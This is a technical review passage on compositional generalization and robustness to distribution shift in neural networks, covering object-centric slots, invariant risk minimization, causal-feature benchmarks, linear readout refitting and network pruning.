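Liang, Qian and colleagues examined the decoder's failure in detail in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their network has no encoder. It receives exact coordinates $x$ and $y$ and must draw a Gaussian bump, a small blurred spot, at that position in an $N \times N$ pixel image. The training bumps cover a square ring around the held-out centre of the image. Training includes every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but not the pairs in the centre.

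The researchers supplied the coordinates $x$ and $y$ in several forms. In one, each value has its own unit. In another, each value activates a row of units, most strongly near the matching position. In a third, each coordinate is a single number. In every form, separate units represent $x$ and $y$, so the input is disentangled by construction.

None of the forms was enough. Some networks could draw bumps just inside the held-out region, where they overlapped with familiar ones. Deeper inside, the networks drew several bumps instead of one. These lay at familiar positions that shared either the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. If $D$ is the decoder, its output was approximately

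$$D(x,y)\approx D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of all the training codes for each coordinate. With one unit per value, the averaged code weakly activates the units for many positions at once. The first term therefore produces remembered bumps in the right column, and the second produces remembered bumps in the right row.

The correct image requires a different operation. The brightness of pixel $(i,j)$ should be

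$$e^{-(i-x)^2/2\sigma^2}\cdot e^{-(j-y)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the bump. This is large only if the pixel is near the requested column *and* the requested row. The network behaves more as if either were enough. Liang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the generated images overlapped, and found a pattern close to that of a rule that counts two inputs as similar if they match in $x$ or in $y$. The kernel theory of Lippl and Stachenfeld implies a related limit, since readouts on a fixed code can add the contributions of new pairs but cannot multiply them.

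### How later layers remix the coordinates

To find out what happened to the coordinates inside the network, the researchers used three measurements at each layer. The simplest was a linear probe for $x$ and $y$. The other two start from the Jacobian $J$, which records how each unit's activity changes when $x$ or $y$ changes slightly. They computed

$$g=J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}g_{xx}&g_{xy}\\ g_{xy}&g_{yy}\end{pmatrix}.$$

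The entry $g_{xx}$ measures how strongly the layer responds to $x$, $g_{yy}$ how strongly it responds to $y$, and $g_{xy}$ how far the two responses point in the same direction. Their factorization score is

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}.$$

It equals 1 if the responses are perpendicular and falls to 0.5 if they are identical. The third measurement, $\sqrt{\det g}$, shows how much the layer stretches or squeezes a small patch of the coordinate plane.

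The probe and the factorization score both declined gradually with depth. In shallow networks that received only two numbers, factorization dropped more sharply, probably because a few layers had to expand those two numbers into a whole image. The stretching became very uneven, especially in the held-out centre. According to the paper, the training images leave a hole in the space of possible outputs. The layers warp the coordinates to fit the images around the hole, and no training example penalizes them for mixing $x$ and $y$ inside it.

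These measurements show that remixing occurs alongside the failure. Experiments that change the network or its training data while keeping $x$ and $y$ separate at the input provide stronger evidence that the processing matters.

The architectural change gives each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ its own learned image of $N$ by $N$ pixels. One penalty pushes each image to consist of only a few simple patterns, and another discourages patterns that single out individual pixels. The network then learns a vertical stripe for each value of $x$ and a horizontal stripe for each value of $y$. Without the penalties, the architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on held-out ones. The penalty on the number of patterns helped only slightly by itself. The penalty on single-pixel patterns helped much more but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both gave the lowest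 error on held-out positions and kept the error on familiar ones low.

The data change adds training images of single stripes, with the missing coordinate set to −1, and keeps the architecture the same. A network trained only on stripes draws a plus sign when given two coordinates, even in a held-out corner of the image. The plus sign is in the right place, but it is the union of the two stripes instead of their intersection. When the training data also includes some bumps from outside the held-out corner, the network draws only the intersection, even inside that corner.

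Stripes also reduce the amount of data needed to place both coordinates correctly 90% of the time. With bumps alone, that amount grows roughly as $N^3$, so doubling the image width multiplies it by eight. With $2N$ stripes and about $7N$ bumps, doubling the width only doubles the amount of data needed.

Both repairs make the network represent each coordinate in the space of the output image. This may also explain why one model passed a test in the 2022 study by Montero and colleagues. The model used a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the code to every pixel location and adds that pixel's coordinates. It gave the correct codes to circles in the centre of the image, where none had appeared in training. But it failed a similar test with two shapes, in which only the squares had been missing from the centre during training.

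The repairs may be hard to extend to factors other than position. A stripe is a natural picture of "this $x$, any $y$", but no picture as obviously represents a shape without a position or a hue without an object. Liang and colleagues themselves don't expect one solution to work for every kind of interaction between factors.

### One slot for each object

Object-centric models separate objects instead of factors. Their encoders produce a set of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. In Slot Attention, the most common design, the slots compete to account for parts of the image, and the decoder draws each slot separately before combining the results. A slot stores one object's colour and position together, but they may still be entangled within it.

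One might expect that a strange object would not change how an object-centric model represents the familiar objects around it. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, trained 250 models, including four object-centric methods and two kinds of VAE, on five datasets of simulated scenes. They changed one object's colour, gave it the texture of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added an object of a new shape. Small readout models then predicted each object's properties from its slot.

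Predictions for the unchanged objects were mostly unaffected, while those for the altered object often became much worse. Retraining the readouts on the altered scenes did not significantly improve them, so the encoder itself had lost or scrambled information. Slots therefore mostly limited the damage to the altered object, which is useful if the task concerns the other objects. The effects of changes to the whole scene were harder to limit. Cropping the image often made the separation of objects much worse, while covering part of it with a grey square had little effect on separation. Property predictions generally became less accurate under both changes.

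The study doesn't establish that slots are more robust than ordinary codes. The VAEs' predictions followed a similar trend, but the researchers could draw no firm conclusion because those predictions were often very close to those of a readout that didn't use the image.

### New combinations within one object

Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, again used the held-out ranges on which disentangled models had failed. They compared Slot Attention with a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE), a relative of the VAE. The errors below are sums of squared pixel differences.

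| Withheld combinations | Model | Error on familiar combinations | Error on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills in half of the hues (3D Shapes) | Slot Attention | 1.63 | 9.76 |
| | WAE | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| Hearts in half of the rotations (dSprites) | Slot Attention | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| | WAE | 7.10 | 14.20 |

On 3D Shapes, people can rarely see errors below about 20, so Slot Attention succeeded and the WAE failed badly. The result for hearts is less clear. Both models' errors roughly doubled, and Slot Attention's errors stayed lower mainly because they started lower. Its hearts had the right outline and angle but were visibly flawed.

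The researchers suspected that a heart in a new rotation contains details the decoder has never drawn, such as the dip at the top pointing in a new direction. They tested this with pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares. All twelve have only straight edges and right angles, so a new rotation of one shape contains few details that the other shapes lack. They used a simplified model with a single slot that separates the shape from the background, and withheld half the rotations of four shapes from training. The model drew the missing rotations well, while the WAE visibly failed on the same data. The model could also draw three shapes that were left out of training entirely, although quality fell when six were left out.

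The model's drawings were good, but a classifier trained to name the shape from the model's code was correct for only 49.9% of withheld combinations, compared with 97.7% of familiar ones. The model may be assembling edges and corners without representing "T" or "W" as a category that stays the same under rotation. Most tests used one training run, after preliminary runs had shown little variation.

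Wiedemer and colleagues found evidence that Slot Attention does not naturally learn to draw new combinations of whole objects either. They showed, in theory and in experiments, that a model can do this if its decoder draws each object independently and adds the results, and if training also makes the encoder invert the decoder on new combinations. Their theory excludes scenes in which objects affect one another's appearance, for example by casting shadows.

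### Slots against dense features at equal cost

The models in these comparisons also differ in size and training. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues controlled more of these differences in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), where models answered questions about images instead of drawing them. They rendered scenes in the style of three existing datasets and reserved 20% of the possible objects for testing. In one dataset, an object is one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. The easy, medium and hard training sets contained progressively fewer of the remaining objects, but each had 40,000 images.

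The ordinary encoder, DINOv2, represents an image with 256 vectors, one for each patch, which are called dense features. The object-centric version, DINOSAURv2, compresses them into seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then answered questions such as how many objects of a certain material a scene contains. For the withheld objects, the table shows accuracy with slots minus accuracy with dense features, in percentage points.

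| Dataset | Layers | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 2 | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| | 5 | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | 2 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| | 5 | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | 2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| | 5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Slots helped most with the small transformer, and their advantage mostly disappeared with the larger one. The larger transformer also needs far more computation to process 256 vectors than seven. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, dense features needed 1.5 times the computation to reach the slots' best accuracy, and finished 3.5 points ahead with three times the computation. On the hard version, they did not catch up even with three times the computation.

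To compare the representations at equal size, the team added a layer that compressed the dense features to seven vectors, and trained this layer along with the transformer. Slots beat the compressed features in all nine comparisons with the small transformer and in seven of nine with the larger one, though with the larger transformer the differences outside CLEVRTex were at most 1.3 points. The team had trained the slot encoders in advance on images from each dataset, an advantage that these comparisons don't control for.

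Kapl and colleagues also gave the transformer the true properties of every object instead of an image. On CLEVRTex, it answered nearly every question about withheld objects correctly after training on the easy set, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the hard one. So even a perfect description of the scene was not enough when the transformer had trained on too few combinations. Adding variety helped more than adding images. With about 16,000 images from the easy set, nearly all the models did at least as well as with all 40,000 from the medium set.

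In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found that compression into slots can lower performance on photographs. They connected slot-based and dense encoders to pretrained language models and tested them on standard benchmarks. With DINOv2 as the base encoder, dense features did better in nearly every comparison, particularly at locating objects from a description. On one benchmark for this task, a seven-billion-parameter language model scored 67.4 with dense features and at most 45.1 with slots.

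The grouping into objects was only part of the problem. For one slot model, the researchers kept its division of the image but replaced each slot's vector with the average of the original features in that region. A simple probe's accuracy at predicting the object's category rose from 49% to 61%, so the slot encoder had discarded information that averaging preserved. These benchmarks don't withhold combinations of properties, so the results don't contradict those of Kapl and colleagues. But they suggest that slot codes could lose their advantage on new combinations in tasks that need finer detail.

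### Changing the processing as well as the code

If later layers tend to mix separate factors, one remedy is to build layers that keep them apart. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, did this with tensor product representations, an older method for storing symbolic structures in vectors. Each property of an object has a role, such as colour, and a filler, such as red. With a vector $r_j$ for each role and $f_j$ for its filler, the object is the sum

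$$O=\sum_j r_j\otimes f_j.$$

The product $r_j\otimes f_j$ is a table of every entry of $r_j$ multiplied by every entry of $f_j$. The role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying $O$ by the role vector for colour removes the other properties and recovers the colour exactly, $r_{\text{colour}}^\top O=f_{\text{colour}}$. TPR-Attention uses this operation to find an object, extract one of its properties, transform that property and attach it to a role in the output.

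Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz tested it on the composition task of Montero and colleagues, using factor values instead of images. To give object 1 the colour of object 2, the layer should compute

$$O_{\text{new}}=O_1-r_{\text{colour}}\otimes f^{(1)}_{\text{colour}}+r_{\text{colour}}\otimes f^{(2)}_{\text{colour}}.$$

This rule does not depend on shape, so it works for a red square even if training contained no red squares. An ordinary layer has to learn from examples that shape is irrelevant to the change.

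They withheld red squares, squares on one side, or large objects on one side, and compared one layer of TPR-Attention with one layer of ordinary attention and one residual layer. All three could copy the first object and then modify it. Averaged over five training runs, TPR-Attention had the lowest loss on the withheld combinations. It kept its advantage when the code also included a component that mixed two of the factors.

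The design favours TPR-Attention, since swapping one filler for another is almost exactly the operation built into the layer. The mixed component is also easier to handle than pixels that depend on both shape and position, because the separate factors remain available beside it. The paper reports its results only as loss curves, and nobody yet knows whether the advantage would persist in a deep network or with factors learned from images. But the layers receive factors that are already separate, without an encoder, so the ordinary layers' higher loss must come from how they use those factors, as the bump decoder's failure did.

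## Benchmarks with natural shifts: causal and invariant features

Nobody knows the true factors behind a hospital's tissue scans, so researchers cannot compute a DCI score for a network trained on them. With such data, they usually look for a weaker kind of structure. They try to isolate the features whose relation to the target stays the same across data sources, and they build the predictor on those features alone. These sources, called domains or environments in this literature, may be hospitals, US states, cameras or years.

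Under this strategy, the predictor ignores features that would help on familiar data so that it might do better elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, advised discarding as little information as is practical.

### Why causes should be stable

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example in which $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

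$$X_1\leftarrow \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The environments differ in $\sigma^2$. The best linear prediction from the cause alone is always $X_1$ itself. The best prediction from both variables is

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2,$$

which changes with the environment. At $\sigma^2=10$ it puts a weight of 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect. Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, which is sensible as long as $X_2$ remains a close copy of $Y$. But if something in a new environment sets $X_2$ to one million, the prediction is wrong by about 900,000, while the predictor that uses only $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

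The argument for causal features is that the mechanism producing the target from its causes stays the same when other variables change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) restates the resulting guarantee that, among the candidate predictors, the causal one has the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. This guarantee requires the features to include every direct cause of the target, and the new domain to differ from the old one only through such interventions.

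Several common shifts fall outside it. The mechanism may change. In Nastl and Hardt's example, smaller classes may improve teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. An unrecorded cause may become more or less common. The causes may also take values that never occurred in training, where a nonlinear relation is unknown. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) excludes this last case by assuming that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factors.

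When the shift is mild, the guarantee still holds but may be of little use, because it concerns only the worst case. If we fit both predictors at $\sigma^2=10$ and use them at $\sigma^2=20$, the mean squared error is about 1 with both variables and 20 with the cause alone. Ignoring the effect helps only if its relation to the target changes a lot.

### Invariant risk minimization

A network trained on photographs has to extract the causes from pixels, rather than read them from columns in a table. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, then fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not what makes an animal a cow.

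Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for an encoder $\Phi$ on which a single readout $w$ is the best possible in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the readout at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

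$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2.$$

For the usual losses, the penalty is zero when multiplying all the predictions by the same number cannot lower the loss in any environment.

Invariant Risk Minimization has been tested on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. The network has to tell low digits from high ones, but colour predicts the label better than shape does. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and a label of $+1$ or $-1$.

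| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The average label for examples with the colour that usually goes with $+1$ is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.6 in environment 2. No single readout on colour is optimal in both, so the constraint rules out an encoder that encodes only colour. The average label for examples with the shape that usually goes with $+1$ is 0.5 in every environment. IRM therefore uses shape and is right 75% of the time in all three environments. A model trained in the ordinary way uses colour and is wrong on 90% of the test cases.

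Colour is an effect of the label in this example, but a confounder or biased selection of images can also link the two. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds versions of Colored MNIST for both cases. With biased selection, the probability of each label given the whole image is the same in every environment, so an ordinary predictor trained on enough varied data would in principle need no correction.

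### How the method fails

The practical version can do worse than ordinary training even with unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates so that shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
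|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with unrestricted readouts | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with linear readouts | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

With linear readouts, IRM learns a predictor that still uses colour. This predictor passes the test because rescaling all its outputs together would not improve it in either training environment. But when shape indicates $+1$ and colour indicates $-1$, it outputs 0.29, although the best value is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. An unrestricted readout could change that output separately, so the predictor would fail the test. All three predictors choose the same class for every input here, so the error affects their confidence but not their accuracy. Adding more training environments of the same kind does not always fix the problem.

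*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ unstable features have a relation that varies by environment. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on the unstable features. Image benchmarks often have four domains and hold one out for testing, which leaves three for training, so a guarantee of this kind would cover at most two unstable dimensions. Variation in background, lighting and drawing style presumably involves more than two.

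For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimizes the IRM objective and nearly matches the ideal predictor on the training data. In environments far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on nearly every input. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero. Identifiability theorems have the same limitation, because conditions on the training distribution do not determine what an encoder does outside it.

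### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later built DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods on image datasets under common rules. It trains each method on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests it on the one left out. The baseline is ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). According to Nastl and Hardt, no method in that comparison systematically beat ERM.

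The appendix to *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, by Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), lists the accuracies of 14 methods on three of the datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; VLCS combines four collections of photographs; and OfficeHome shows 65 categories of objects in four styles.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
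|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 |

Only two of the 13 alternatives, CORAL and SagNet, beat ordinary training on all three datasets, and never by more than 2.2 points.

Vuong and colleagues reported in 2025 that methods based on invariant prediction, aligned features or data augmentation still did not consistently beat ordinary training, whereas ensembles did, by a large margin. An explicit ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. A version that takes less compute, used in SWAD, averages the weights that one network had at different points in its training. Neither procedure tries to identify causes or separate factors.

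Vuong and colleagues offer an explanation. A predictor that works in every domain must be optimal in all the training domains, and its representation must keep all the information the input contains about the stable features. Methods that enforce invariance across a few domains can violate these conditions by removing useful information, while ensembles encourage models to keep it. This report calls such a loss a lack of informativeness about the stable features, which has no direct connection to how the representation arranges them.

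### Sixteen tasks with named variables

IRM has to find the causes by itself, so it might perform poorly because it fails to find them, even if relying on causes is a good idea. When the data is a table of named variables, people can pick out the causes themselves, as Nastl and Hardt did for 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark.

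The researchers consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and labelled a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set adds features whose effect is plausible but uncertain, or that the target may also affect. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

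| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness on each feature set, about 42,000 models in all. They chose among these models by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. Models with every feature had the highest accuracy, up to statistical error, in the training domains and the new ones in all 16 tasks. The arguably causal set likewise beat the causal set in all 16.

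Causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal set. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where its models simply predicted the majority outcome. The drops with all features and with the arguably causal set were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. Anti-causal features were of little use alone, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM and four related causal methods, and none of these methods outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data seldom found any.

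Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check these findings. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. The findings held except in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in the new domain rose when they removed the variable for the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

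The 16 out of 16 result for the strictly causal sets is weaker evidence than it appears, because in seven tasks models with those features essentially predicted the majority label. In those tasks, the features contained too little information to test whether causal relations are stable. The accuracy of a constant prediction changes between domains only because the share of each label changes. The arguably causal sets, often two thirds of the features, provide a fairer test, and they also failed to beat the full set. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data nearly always had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data.

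### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining concept shift, a change between domains in how a feature relates to the target. They used plots that Nastl and Hardt had published for their own data, and chose income, voting and public health coverage, three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly.

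Many features labelled causal had some of the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and two kinds of disability in the coverage task. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. If a supposed cause changes its relation to the target, either the label is wrong or an unrecorded variable is affecting that relation. Either way, the guarantee for causal predictors doesn't apply, and a model that can also use stable non-causal features should be expected to perform better.

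A simulation illustrates the opposite case. Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

with $x$ as the causal feature, $\mathbf r$ as the non-causal ones, and $s=1$ in training. Take a single $r$, independent of $x$, with $b=1$ and all variances equal to 1. After training on plenty of data, a linear model with both features has a mean squared error of 1 if $s$ stays at 1, and a model with $x$ alone has an error of 2. If $s$ flips to $-1$, the errors are 5 and 2. The equation treats $\mathbf r$ in the same way as $x$, however, so the result demonstrates the value of a stable coefficient, whatever causes what.

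The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings leave the theory intact and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. They showed that, on these tasks, careful people with access to the research literature gained nothing by restricting a model to the features they judged causal. Machlanski and colleagues gave a good reason why, at least for three tasks, but did not produce a real dataset on which the causal predictor does better. Their argument also makes the advice to use causal features harder to follow, because if expert judgment doesn't pick out the stable features, one has to find them using data from several domains, which is what IRM was meant to do.

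Better test cases may exist. Nastl and Hardt cite earlier research suggesting that causal methods help predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and hospital mortality after a change in the clinical record system.

### Sparse and shared features on six benchmarks

Fumero and colleagues return to the stronger aim of separating all the factors, and they test the result on shifts not designed around known factors. As in Lachapelle and colleagues' approach, many tasks share an encoder, and each task's linear readout should need only a few features. Fumero and colleagues also require tasks to reuse the same features where possible.

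Training proceeds in small tasks, each a classification problem with a few dozen labelled images. For a batch of $T$ tasks with $C$ classes, the method fits readout weights $\phi$ with the penalty

$$\frac{\alpha}{TC}\sum_{t,c,m}|\phi_{t,m,c}|\;-\;\beta\sum_m\tilde\phi_m\log\tilde\phi_m,$$

where $\tilde\phi_m$ is feature $m$'s share of the total absolute weight. It then updates the encoder to lower the error of these readouts on other images from the same tasks. The $\alpha$ term favours sparse readouts. The $\beta$ term is an entropy, which is low when the tasks concentrate their weight on the same features. Suppose an encoder stores position twice, and two tasks each need it. The $\alpha$ term is the same whether the tasks use one copy or both, but the entropy is zero if they share a copy and $\log 2$ if they don't.

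On synthetic images with known factors, this worked as intended. In one experiment on dSprites, the DCI disentanglement score was 28 out of 100 without penalties, 72 with the sparsity penalty alone and 99 with both. In another experiment, networks were trained on tasks that involved at most two factors and tested on tasks that combined five. Their accuracy was 59.9% without the penalties and 76.8% with them. But across four datasets, the penalties also raised informativeness, which went from 88 to 96 on dSprites.

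The six other benchmarks include CivilComments, where a model detects toxic comments, and Camelyon17, where it detects tumours in tissue scans from different hospitals. Waterbirds is only partly natural because its images are photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in about 95% of the training images.

| Benchmark | Accuracy measured on | Ordinary training | Fumero and colleagues |
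|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Held-out domains | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| VLCS | Held-out domains | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| OfficeHome | Held-out domains | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 52.1 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | Worst demographic group | 56.5 | 75.5 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 70.3 | 74.1 |

The gains are largest where a known spurious correlation causes the errors. On CivilComments, the method also beat GroupDRO, which reached 69% with group labels that Fumero and colleagues did not use.

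It is much less clear that disentanglement produced the gains. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure disentanglement on real data, that the assumptions of their theorem probably fail there, and that a single set of true factors may not exist. Their training procedure could also help by itself. They explain that in datasets with two classes, the tasks are so small that some lack the spurious correlation by chance, which pushes the encoder to represent other features. On synthetic data they ran the same training without the penalties, but on the real benchmarks they compared the full method with ordinary training and other published methods, which differ from it in more than the penalties.

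One result on Camelyon17 does isolate the effect of a single component, the final readout. Fumero and colleagues kept their trained encoder and applied the sharing penalty again when fitting the readout. Accuracy at the new hospital rose from 74.1% to 85.5%, but it fell from 93.2% to 90.4% on familiar hospitals and from 89.9% to 84.0% on a separate out-of-domain validation set. Since the encoder did not change, the 11-point gain at the new hospital came entirely from how the readout used its features.

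### Refitting the last layer

A low score under shift can mean that the representation lacks the right information, or that the readout uses the wrong part of it. *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by freezing the encoder and training a new linear readout on a small amount of labelled data from the shifted domain. If accuracy recovers, the representation had the right information and the old readout used the wrong part of it. The paper calls the improvement the linear head bias.

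They compared encoders trained on labels with self-supervised encoders, which learn to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image, and with autoencoders, including the VAE and beta-VAE. In the artificial dataset MNIST-CIFAR, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a plane. Each digit always appears with the same vehicle in training, but digit and vehicle are unrelated in the test, and the readout has to name the vehicle. The table gives each kind of encoder's average accuracy on shifted data.

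| Dataset | Encoder | Readout fitted on training data | Readout fitted on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Supervised | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| | Self-supervised | 51.3 | 86.1 |
| | Autoencoder | 50.6 | 79.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Supervised | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| | Self-supervised | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| | Autoencoder | 55.2 | 86.9 |
| FMoW | Supervised | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| | Self-supervised | 22.3 | 29.6 |
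| | Autoencoder | 15.5 | 22.8 |

On MNIST-CIFAR, all three kinds of encoder do about as well as guessing (50%) with the usual readout. Refitting the readout shows that only the supervised encoder failed to represent the vehicle in a form that a linear readout can use. The digit alone was enough to predict every training label, so training on labels did not require the encoder to represent anything else.

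The natural shifts are less extreme. On Camelyon17, refitting the readout eliminated the 24-point gap between autoencoders and supervised encoders, so the autoencoders' disadvantage came from the readout. On FMoW, a set of satellite images from five continents, accuracy in the worst group stayed low for every encoder, and the supervised encoder kept its lead.

Comparing the beta-VAE with an ordinary VAE gives a rough check on whether an objective designed for disentanglement helps with natural shifts. After refitting, the beta-VAE scored 87.1% on Camelyon17 and the ordinary VAE scored 88.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both scored 21.7% on FMoW. Shi and colleagues did not measure disentanglement, and a higher $\beta$ doesn't reliably increase it, so these results are evidence about the objective more than about disentangled codes.

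Refitting needs labelled examples from the new domain, so it can serve as a diagnostic but not as a remedy for an unforeseen shift. It also detects only information that a linear readout can extract. With very few examples, a low score may mean that the information is hard to learn rather than missing.

Fumero and colleagues ran a version of this control when they tested how well their encoder adapts to a new domain. They fitted the same kind of readout on its features and on those of an ordinary network. The table shows the averages with no labelled data from the new domain and with ten labelled examples per class. For Waterbirds, the average is taken over the four combinations of bird and background.

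| Benchmark | No new data: ordinary | No new data: Fumero and colleagues | Ten examples: ordinary | Ten examples: Fumero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Waterbirds | 78.0 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 89.2 |

On Waterbirds, the advantage falls from about ten points to five, which suggests that much of it came from the ordinary network's readout relying on the background. On OfficeHome it shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.0, while on PACS and VLCS it grows slightly. So the encoder does seem better in some respect, at least for learning from few examples. Refitting can't show whether its features are better separated, more informative or simply less dominated by the background, since any of the three would raise the new readout's accuracy.

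## Networks with few connections: pruning and sparse training

A sparse readout leaves out most of a representation's features. Engineers can also remove connections throughout a network, so that each unit depends on only a few others. They usually do this to save memory and computation, but their experiments also show how a sparser network performs on unfamiliar data.

### Ways to remove connections

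Setting a weight to zero removes a connection, so a network with 90% sparsity has lost 90% of its connections. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) sorts the common methods for removing connections into three groups. The first group, traditional methods, uses magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. These methods either prune gradually during training or prune once after normal training and then train the network for a short further period.

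Rewinding methods come from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. To look for one, researchers train the whole network, delete the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the rest to their values at or near the start of training, and train again. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). In a variant called learning-rate rewinding, the remaining weights keep their trained values and only the learning-rate schedule restarts.

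Initialization methods never train the weights. They start from a random network and use the training data to choose which weights to delete.

### Why deletion might help or hurt

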